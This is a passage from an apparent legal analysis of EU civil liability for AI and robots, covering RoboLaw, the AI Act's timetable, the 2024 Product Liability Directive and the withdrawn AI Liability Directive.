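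The experts saw no need for legal personhood. They reasoned that if a car had enough assets to compensate its victims, making it a person would be a formality, and if it did not, the victims would pursue whoever benefited from it. They also gave compensation funds a small role, mainly for accidents involving uninsured or unidentified technology, whereas RoboLaw's scheme for prostheses would have replaced lawsuits with a fund.

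### Bertolini and Episcopo's objections

Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo, a private-law researcher in Pisa, gave the most detailed reply from RoboLaw's side in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Their article cites the Guidelines and an earlier RoboLaw taxonomy of robots. These citations show the project's influence on critics of the Commission's advisers, but not on the advisers themselves.

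Bertolini and Episcopo argued that "artificial intelligence and other emerging digital technologies" is too broad a category for any liability rule. People stop calling a technology AI once it becomes familiar, and the technologies they do call AI share no legally useful feature. Autonomy is not such a feature, for example, because a robotic prosthesis is supposed to obey its wearer. Doctors, financial intermediaries and drivers already face different liability rules for good reasons, and those reasons still apply when they use AI. Bertolini and Episcopo therefore defended the case-by-case approach, and pointed out that lawmakers had already followed it for drones and automated cars.

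The experts had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that no single solution could suit every technology, and they treated a delivery robot differently from a surgical robot or a smart home. The objection would be decisive against a statute that imposed the same liability on all AI, but the experts had not proposed one. The critics also underrate the ability of general rules, such as the law of negligence, to cover future inventions without being rewritten for each one.

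A second objection was that the distinction between high and low risk is circular. The experts wanted strict liability for technology that may typically cause significant harm. They said that significance depends on how frequent and severe the harm is, but set no threshold for either, so operators would learn only in court which rule applied to them. There is also often little accident data for a new technology. Bertolini and Episcopo added that a smart-home device could burn down a house and kill the guests, and that trading or diagnostic software could do great damage without physically moving. They argued that legislators could avoid the uncertainty by listing the high-risk applications, but that this would make the definition superfluous.

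The experts' definition is more fairly described as vague than circular. Its benchmark was the set of risks for which the law already imposed strict liability, and a heavy robot travelling along a pavement plainly has more in common with a car than a robot vacuum cleaner does. A definition is also useful alongside a list, since legislators need some reason to include one application and leave out another. The example of the burning house is a harder objection to answer. The guests could sue the producer, but they might have to prove a defect in a device that the fire had destroyed.

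The most practical objection concerns small claims. Suppose a household robot does €2,000 of damage and an engineer would charge €5,000 to interpret its log. The producer hands over the log, so no presumption arises, and the owner gives up. If thousands of owners do the same, the producer avoids a large part of the cost of the damage its product causes. Bertolini and Episcopo would rather have the law presume both the defect and the causal link, and let the producer disprove them.

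The experts' best answer to the objection is a separate proposal to reverse the burden of proving a defect or fault. It would apply once a victim has shown that the technology caused the harm, if proving the defect or fault would be disproportionately difficult or expensive. A claim over the household robot seems to qualify, even if the producer has disclosed everything. But the owner would have to spend money persuading a court that the expense was disproportionate, and would usually still have to prove causation. The objection therefore largely succeeds for minor damage by low-risk machines.

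Bertolini and Episcopo also complained that operator liability adds defendants when victims need one obvious person to sue. The experts' suggestion that legislators designate an operator for each automated car would solve this only by making the rule specific to cars. In 2014 Bertolini had worried mostly about producers facing too many lawsuits, but by 2021 he was at least as worried about victims who could not afford to sue. He still favoured no-fault funds and still would not rule out personhood for particular machines.

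### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act regulates how companies develop, sell and use AI, but does not compensate accident victims. Its term "high-risk" has a different purpose from "increased risk" in the 2019 report, where it determined what a victim would have to prove. A surgical robot can be high-risk under the Act but, in the experts' view, not need strict liability.

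The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. High-risk AI systems are legal but heavily regulated. Certain other systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Most other AI systems, such as spam filters, face almost no specific requirements.

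A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if EU law requires an independent body to assess that product before sale. For products, the Act's measure of risk therefore comes mostly from older sector-specific laws. This makes the classification more predictable than the one Bertolini and Episcopo criticised, because a manufacturer can look up whether its product needs an outside assessment.

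Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation and allow human oversight. The systems must also record events automatically. These records resemble RoboLaw's black boxes, but they are mainly meant to help providers, users and authorities monitor the systems, and the Act gives an injured patient no right to see them.

A provider can show compliance with the AI Act by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. RoboLaw recommended a separate standard for each class of device, but the Act's requirements are the same for a recruitment program and a surgical robot. Meeting these requirements also does not give providers the relief from lawsuits that RoboLaw proposed.

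The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. RoboLaw's case-by-case approach seems hard to apply to general-purpose models, because its questions make sense only once somebody has built a product with the model, and the same model may draft contracts for one customer and control a robot for another.

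### The amended timetable

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards and the national authorities were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published a package of changes, the "digital omnibus", on 19 November 2025, and the part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

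A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A surgical robot launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale to private clinics for years under the old rules. RoboLaw's scheme would have had the same problem, because it could not have certified any device until someone had written the standard.

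Other parts of the Act have kept their original dates or been expanded. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the duties concerning chatbots and deepfakes were not postponed.

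### RoboLaw's four applications under the Act

Annex I of the Act divides EU product laws into two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, manufacturers of high-risk AI must comply with both the Act and the sector's own law. For products covered by Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the sector's law.

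| Application | Source of the AI requirements | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | Vehicle law | No single date |
| Surgical robots that use AI | AI Act and medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Robotic prostheses that use AI | AI Act and medical device law, if an independent body must assess the device | 2 August 2028 |
| Care robots without a medical purpose | Machinery law, if an independent body must assess the robot | By 2 August 2028 |

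Automated cars were the experts' clearest candidate for strict liability, yet they are largely outside the AI Act. They belong to Section B, and manufacturers need approval under vehicle law. The Commission adopted specific approval rules for fully automated driving in 2022, and it must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules. The 2026 amendments also allow member states to authorise road tests of AI in such products, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

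How the AI Act treats a surgical robot depends largely on what the robot does. The robots that RoboLaw studied reproduced a surgeon's hand movements, and a robot that does only this is probably not an AI system under the Act, which requires such a system to infer how to produce its outputs. If AI guides the instruments, the robot will normally be high-risk, because medical device law requires an independent assessment. The hospital must then assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. This partly addresses RoboLaw's concern about untrained surgeons, but there is no European certificate, and a hospital with an older type of robot has no such duty under the Act.

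Prostheses show a weakness in the AI Act's use of medical device classes to decide which AI is high-risk. Manufacturers can usually certify devices in the lowest class themselves, so if an external prosthetic hand falls into that class, its AI is not high-risk under the product route, however sophisticated it is. A hand with an implanted neural interface would need an independent assessment and so could be high-risk. Yet either hand could fail while its wearer is driving, as in RoboLaw's example. Medical device law classifies the hand by features such as whether it is implanted, which have little to do with what the wearer will be doing when it fails.

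Care robots are the best example of how much regulation still depends on the application. A robot that fetches objects around the house is ordinarily machinery, which legislators moved from Section A to Section B in July 2026 to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's provisions on logs, so machinery law may require some care robots to have a version of the black box that Bertolini wanted for them. Until suitable machinery standards exist, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards.

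A care robot intended to treat or monitor a patient may instead be a medical device, which would put it back in Section A. Requirements within Section A may also come to vary by product, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where sector law already gives equivalent protection and parts of the AI Act need not apply. If a household robot analyses its owner's face to infer whether she is sad, that function falls under emotion recognition in Annex III. The robot's provider would have to meet the AI Act's own requirements for that function from 2 December 2027, eight months before the deadline for the machinery rules on the rest of the robot.

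## Who pays for damage: the liability directives, 2020–2026

### The Parliament's proposal and Bertolini's 2020 study

The EU institutions dealt with compensation for victims separately from the AI Act. In October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the Act, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation on damage from AI systems. The resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), included a complete draft of the regulation and passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

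Under the draft, the operator of a high-risk AI system would be strictly liable for the harm the system caused. If a delivery robot hit a pedestrian, she could claim from the company that sent it out and often also from the firm that continuously supplied its data and software. The two companies could divide the compensation between themselves afterwards. Neither could avoid liability by proving that it had been careful or that the robot had acted autonomously, and both would need insurance. The Commission would keep an exhaustive list of high-risk systems and review it at least every six months.

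For systems not on the list, the operator would be liable only if it was at fault, but the court would presume fault. The operator could rebut that presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every update. A surgical robot would probably have stayed off the list, because the Parliament was mainly worried about harm to strangers in public places, whom it contrasted with hospital patients who agree to an operation.

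The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. All the victims of an accident shared the same cap, so if a driverless bus injured four people with losses of €1 million each, they would receive €500,000 each. The victims could still sue the producer if the bus was defective. Even so, the caps fit poorly with the Parliament's principle that victims should have the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm.

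The Parliament now considered legal personality for AI unnecessary. It also rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme, and suggested temporary national funds only for exceptional cases. It accepted that rules for each sector were preferable, but thought a common framework was still necessary.

Three months earlier, the Legal Affairs Committee had received a study that built on RoboLaw's reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2020) argued for a case-by-case approach to AI. For each class of AI that needed new rules, he would apply the risk-management approach by making one party, named in advance, strictly liable. As in 2014, he wanted liability law to focus on compensation.

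The party that pays the victim does not have to bear the whole cost. If a company sells 10,000 household robots a year and expects them to cause 50 accidents costing €2,000 each, it can cover the expected compensation by adding €10 to the price of each robot. If a supplier's faulty sensor caused an accident, the company can recover the money from the supplier in a separate lawsuit, without involving the victims. Bertolini based this approach on EU consumer sales law, under which the buyer of faulty goods claims from the shop, even though the shop did not make them.

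Bertolini applied the same reasoning to a diagnostic program with a known error rate of 5%. A patient might sue a doctor for following the program when it was wrong or for ignoring it when it was right, so doctors might order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. Product liability might not help the patient, because an error within the disclosed rate is not necessarily a defect. He suggested shielding the doctor and making either the hospital or the program's producer liable regardless of fault.

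Bertolini's study connects RoboLaw to the 2020 debate because he was an author of both, but its influence on the resolution is doubtful. Parliament cited Nevejans's 2016 study as a source, but not Bertolini's. It agreed with him that whoever controls the risk should be strictly liable, but the Commission's liability experts had recommended something similar in 2019. Parliament also required insurance for every listed system, although Bertolini had warned that a general duty to insure could discourage technologies for which insurers lacked data.

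In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead of the regulation that the Parliament had drafted. One covered defective products and the other covered fault-based claims involving AI. Only the directive on products became law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original start date was 10 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed it. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so two owners of the same model may have different rights for years.

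Under the basic rule, victims must still prove a defect, but the range of products and defendants has changed, and so have the ways victims can prove their case.

All commercial software now counts as a product, whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is treated as a manufacturer. This settles a doubt Bertolini raised about cloud-based diagnostic programs. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product is liable for the software's defects.

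When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Bertolini reached the same conclusion about learning machines in 2013, but there is no sign that the legislators took it from him.

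Under the 1985 directive, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. That defence no longer applies to defects in software, updates or connected digital services under the manufacturer's control, or to the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a care robot works well for two years and then an update makes it misjudge stairs, the manufacturer is liable for the resulting falls. If the manufacturer had issued a fix and the owner had not installed it, the manufacturer might owe the owner less or nothing.

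A victim can sue the manufacturer and the maker of a defective component, including a software supplier. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can sue the company that stores and ships the product. Shops and some online marketplaces become liable if they cannot identify their supplier or another responsible company in the EU within a month. A hospital or delivery company that only uses a defective product is not liable under the directive, whereas the Parliament's 2020 draft had concentrated on such users.

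Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible. They must consider trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which matters for AI because most victims could do little with thousands of pages of raw data.

The directive also contains several rebuttable presumptions. A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. A product without legally required logs breaks such a rule. If the victim has established a defect and such defects typically cause that kind of damage, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

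A further presumption applies when a case remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, for example because the victim would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The victim then need only show that the defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Under the recitals, the victim must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it. This partly answers Bertolini and Episcopo's objection about small claims, since the owner of a €2,000 household robot may not need an expensive technical report. But "likely" has no precise definition, and a cautious court may still want an expert.

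Producers keep the development risk defence in a narrower form. A manufacturer must show that the most advanced scientific knowledge available at any time while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. A company that can still update a robot in 2030 therefore cannot rely only on what scientists knew when it sold the robot in 2027. It is unclear how the defence applies to machines that learn. A manufacturer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular mistake, and the victim might reply that everyone knew the machine could learn dangerous behaviour.

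Member states can exclude the defence for particular kinds of product or keep existing exclusions. They have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

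National laws will still differ after every state has transposed the directive. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny producers the development risk defence, while Germany will generally allow it. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a lower threshold for the presumption in difficult cases. That may conflict with the directive, which allows states to be stricter or more lenient only where it expressly says so.

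### The robotic hand under the new rules

In RoboLaw's example, a robotic hand loses its grip while its wearer is driving, and the crash injures the wearer and a pedestrian. Suppose the manufacturer sold the hand in 2027 in a country that had transposed the directive.

If the hand's records show that a motor failed just before the car left the road, the wearer has a strong case. Letting go of a steering wheel without a command is an obvious malfunction, and driving is a foreseeable use, so the court should presume a defect. It will probably also presume the causal link, because a crash is the kind of damage one would expect when a driver's hand suddenly lets go.

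RoboLaw's researchers worried about the case in which nobody could tell whether a prosthetic hand's motor had failed or the wearer had given a clumsy command. The wearer can now ask for the manufacturer's test results and any data that the hand transmitted. If the manufacturer refuses to obey a disclosure order, the court presumes a defect. If it complies but the neural interface is still too complex to explain, the wearer needs to show only that a defect is likely. Evidence of similar failures in other hands of the same model would help a great deal. Without such evidence, a clumsy command may seem just as likely, and the wearer may lose.

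The crash may also have destroyed the hand and its records. The manufacturer then has nothing to disclose, and the court cannot presume a defect from a failure to disclose. The wearer would have a stronger case if the law had required the hand to keep logs and the manufacturer had left that function out. But the AI Act's logging rules may cover a hand with an implanted interface and not a simpler external one.

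If the wearer wins, the manufacturer must pay for the injuries and the damaged car, but not for the hand itself. The motor's maker is also liable if a defect in the motor caused the failure. If the wearer carelessly ignored a safety update, the court could reduce the wearer's compensation, but not the pedestrian's. If the pedestrian claims from the car's insurer instead, the insurer may take over the claim against the manufacturer, which is the kind of lawsuit that Bertolini had wanted to prevent in 2014.

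EU legislators adopted neither RoboLaw's no-fault fund nor its exemption for certified manufacturers. Article 15 of the directive prevents national law from limiting or excluding a producer's liability to victims, so a member state could not introduce RoboLaw's exemption on its own. The directive also drops the optional cap on liability in the 1985 directive. Certification gives no general protection, since following a legal requirement is a defence only if the requirement itself made the product defective.

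Member states may still use compensation funds, preferably financed without public money, for victims who cannot hold anyone liable under the directive or whose defendants are insolvent. The recitals also leave room for schemes outside liability law, such as those some countries have for harm from medicines that are not defective. A country could therefore create a fund for users of prostheses, but the users would keep the right to sue the manufacturer.

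### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant for claims that product liability does not cover. Product liability can compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product, but not for discrimination or purely financial losses alone. It also does not cover an employer or hospital that carelessly uses an AI system that has no defect.

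Suppose an employer feeds irrelevant data into a recruitment program, contrary to its duties under the AI Act, and the program rejects a good candidate. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the employer to disclose its records if the candidate's claim was plausible. If the employer refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty.

The candidate would also have had to show that the employer's mistake was reasonably likely to have influenced the program and that the rejection caused her loss. The court would then have presumed that the mistake led to the rejection, unless the employer proved otherwise. National law would still have determined what counted as fault and which losses she could recover.

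In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement. It left open whether it would make another proposal or take a different approach. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat responsible for the proposal in the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who worked on the consumer protection committee's opinion, considered the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

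### Bertolini's 2025 study

In July 2025, before the formal withdrawal, the Parliament published another study for the Legal Affairs Committee. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) found both directives inadequate.

His main objection to the new product directive is that victims must still prove a defect. Manufacturers in a heavily regulated market should rarely sell unsafe products, yet AI systems will sometimes cause harm even when carefully designed. If a diagnostic program is right 95% of the time, as promised, a patient it misdiagnoses may have no defect to prove, however generous the rules on evidence. He also criticises the development risk defence and the lack of compensation for damage to the product itself, which may be the largest loss when an expensive robot crashes. The last complaint is weaker, because the owner can insure the robot or may have a claim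 against the seller.

He was harsher about the AI Liability Directive. Victims would have had to prove a great deal before they could benefit from the presumption, and courts would have had to fit it into each member state's own fault rules. He expected judges to use more familiar national rules instead. He thought keeping the proposal unchanged would have been even worse than withdrawing it, because it could have obstructed a better law.

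Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The victim would not have to prove fault or a defect, and the operator could spread the cost through insurance, prices and claims against its suppliers. He took his definition of the operator from the Parliament's 2020 draft, but suggested the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" as an alternative. A law that made both liable would have to specify which one the victim should sue, or it would lose the advantage of a single defendant.

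For a surgical robot, this would work much like RoboLaw's hospital rule, because the hospital, as the operator, could pay the patient first and then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

His view of the chilling effect changed more. In 2014 it was his reason for exempting certified producers from lawsuits. By 2025 he thought that complicated lawsuits and doubt about who was liable discouraged both producers and customers, and that a clear strict liability rule would help. The 2014 paper in Heusel and colleagues had already allowed that strict liability might become uncontroversial once driverless cars were advanced enough. But he now also complained that the law did not attribute damage to the companies that design autonomous machines and profit from them.

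Bertolini also gave up much of the case-by-case approach. In the 2020 study, he had called distinctions based on a technology's anticipated risk "insufficient and unnecessary", but in 2025 he used the high-risk category to decide which systems needed strict liability. The AI Act had defined that category more clearly by then, which answered part of his objection. The category still fits robotic hands badly. It is also unclear who would count as a hand's operator, because the wearer controls the hand in everyday life.

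### The case against new liability rules

Bertolini accepts that victims have some protection without special rules for AI, because general negligence and contract law also apply. In its 2020 resolution, the European Parliament likewise saw no need to revise liability law completely. Courts have not yet applied the new product directive to any accident, so lawmakers would have to guess which victims still needed help.

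Strict liability for AI alone could also discourage people from using a system that is better than a human. Suppose a radiologist misses 8 tumours in every 100, 2 of them through carelessness, while a program misses only 5. Under negligence law, a hospital that relies on the radiologist pays for 2 mistakes. If it were strictly liable for the program, it would pay for 5, even though the program finds 3 more tumours. The hospital could insure itself and raise its prices, but the safer option would still cost it more. Making hospitals pay for every missed tumour, whether a radiologist or a program missed it, would remove this problem, but it would mean reforming medical liability in general.

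Bertolini's best argument for acting anyway is that member states will otherwise write their own rules. Germany had already legislated on automated driving, and Italy was considering an AI bill when he wrote. Differing national rules would raise legal costs for companies that sell in several countries, and people injured by the same product would have different rights depending on the country. But negligence law has always varied across the EU without preventing companies from selling cars and machines in every member state. An EU strict liability rule is easier to justify for systems such as delivery robots, which can injure strangers who never agreed to the risk, than for everything on the AI Act's high-risk list.

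The Commission does not seem to have proposed a replacement for the AI Liability Directive in 2026. It must evaluate the new product liability directive by 9 December 2030, and a public database of court judgments should help show whether the presumptions work for people with small claims.
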